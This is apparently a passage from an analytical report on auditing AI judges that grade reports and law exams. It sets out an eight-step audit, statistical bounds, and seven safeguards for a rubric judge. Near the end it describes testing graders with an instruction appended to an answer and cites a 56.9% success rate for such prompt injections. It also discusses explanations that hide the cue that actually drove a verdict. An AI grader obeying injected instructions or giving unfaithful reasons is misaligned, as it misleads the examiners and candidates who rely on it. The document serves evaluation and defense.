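| Step | Main cost | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model version, prompt and rubric | Little, if the supplier allows it | No, but an outsider can record the dates of all runs |
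| 2. Sample passed and flagged reports | Access to past reports and verdicts | Only with public or donated reports |
| 3. Rerun the reports unchanged | One run per report | Yes |
| 4. Check the stated faults against the reports | Expert time | Yes |
| 5. Change a cue, such as the author label | One run per report, plus reading the explanations | Yes |
| 6. Edit the features the explanation cites | Careful writing and many runs | Yes |
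| 7. Repair the named faults and resubmit | Real work on the report, plus several runs | Yes, ideally with the author |
| 8. Report each failure rate separately | Little | Yes, for the steps completed |

The version comes first because a supplier's update can change the verdicts halfway through the audit. Nagl cites a study in which updates shifted an AI judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. An outsider can catch a large change by running a few of the same reports at the start and end of the audit.

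The results apply only to the prompt the council fixed. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which tests AI graders on two computer-science exams, recommends against deploying a grader based on its accuracy with a single prompt. It warns that a grader can suddenly mark far too low under some prompts, which a test with one prompt can't reveal. The council should try a second wording before it relies on the tool, and repeat the audit if it later changes the prompt.

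Authors will complain about an undeserved "Needs work" but not about an undeserved "Pass", so the sample must include reports that passed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked three AI-written judgments from a Polish exam for members of a public-procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the official committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. An audit of only the answers that GPT-4o failed would have missed these three. In the invented batch of 1,000 reports, 40 of the 720 passes were wrong, so a random sample of 100 passes would contain about five or six wrong ones.

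The plain reruns have to come before the cue test because they show how often verdicts change when the input stays the same. Checking the claims comes before editing because the report may not have the fault that the edit is meant to repair.

People's time will cost more than the runs. The AAAI-26 system produced a long review for less than a dollar, so three runs on each of 300 reports might cost under $900. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues needed about nine and a half minutes for each criticism they rated. At that rate, if each explanation contained five claims, checking all of them in 300 reports would take nearly 240 hours, and checking only the main claim in each would take about 48 hours.

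Editing is slower, so the council might choose 30 reports for it. For each, a tester could prepare one version with the cited fault repaired and another with the same amount of irrelevant text, then run the original and both edited versions ten times each, for a total of 900 runs. She should write down beforehand which changes in the score she would accept, as Nagl recommends, because it is easy to excuse a result afterwards.

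In the repair step, the author should fix everything the explanation names, all at once, and change nothing else. If the new version still fails in most runs, either the explanation left something out or the repair was not good enough. An expert has to decide which, so this step is the hardest to score fairly.

Suppose the main stated claim turns out to be true in all 300 reports. If the real rate of false claims were *p*, the chance of finding none would be

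(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of false claims is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this bound. Thirty clean checks would therefore give an upper bound of nearly 10%.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Five claims from one report aren't independent, because one misread table could make all of them false, so 60 reports with five claims each don't count as 300 checks. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, so if the council draws 150 passed reports and 150 flagged ones and finds no false claims, it should give a separate bound of about 2% for each group.

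The bound also covers only the type of failure that the checker looked for. A tool could list no false faults in 300 reports and still change its verdict when the author label changes, yet never give the label as a reason. Averaging the results of the two checks would hide this second failure. The council should publish the number of failures and the number of checks for each step, and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

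### Seven safeguards for an AI examiner

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a "trustworthy rubric judge", the survey's term for an AI that marks a law exam criterion by criterion and suggests a grade to the examiner.

| Safeguard | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. A rubric of small criteria written for the task, with credit for defensible alternative arguments | Score and explanation |
| 2. A quoted passage for every credit, which a program looks up in the answer | Explanation |
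| 3. Test answers with known outcomes before use | Score only |
| 4. Repeated runs, with the variation traced to its sources | Score only |
| 5. Comparison with independent, blind human grades | Score only |
| 6. An examiner who reads every answer, reviews the flagged problems and decides | Score and explanation |
| 7. Records of versions, prompts, quotes and human changes, with data protection | Score and explanation |

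The safeguards that test the judge (3 to 5) check only its score. The quotation check comes closest to testing the explanation, but the program can confirm only that the quoted passage exists. Nagl leaves the examiner to decide whether the passage means what the judge claims and whether it deserves the points. A complaint such as "the method is not described" has no passage to quote, so the judge must give a reason instead. None of the seven safeguards tests whether the quoted passage or the stated reason affected the score.

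Closing that gap would take little extra work. One of the proposed test answers is a real answer with a decisive argument removed, and the judge must give it a lower score. If the tester also recorded whether the judge's explanation had cited that argument, the same runs would provide evidence on faithfulness. Another test adds an instruction addressed to the judge at the end of the answer. The survey cites a study in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders. When one succeeds, the tester should also check whether the explanation mentions it.

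The eight-step audit, in turn, needs something like the fifth safeguard. Its steps examine the tool's reasons and consistency, but to find out whether the verdicts are right, a council also needs experts to judge a sample of reports without seeing the tool's output. The experts should also judge independently of each other, so that the council can compare how much the tool disagrees with them to how much they disagree with each other.

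The sixth safeguard takes the most work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items for the combined result to be as accurate as human marking. No study has yet tested whether examiners catch an AI judge's confident mistakes in legal answers, so it is also unclear how well this safeguard would work.
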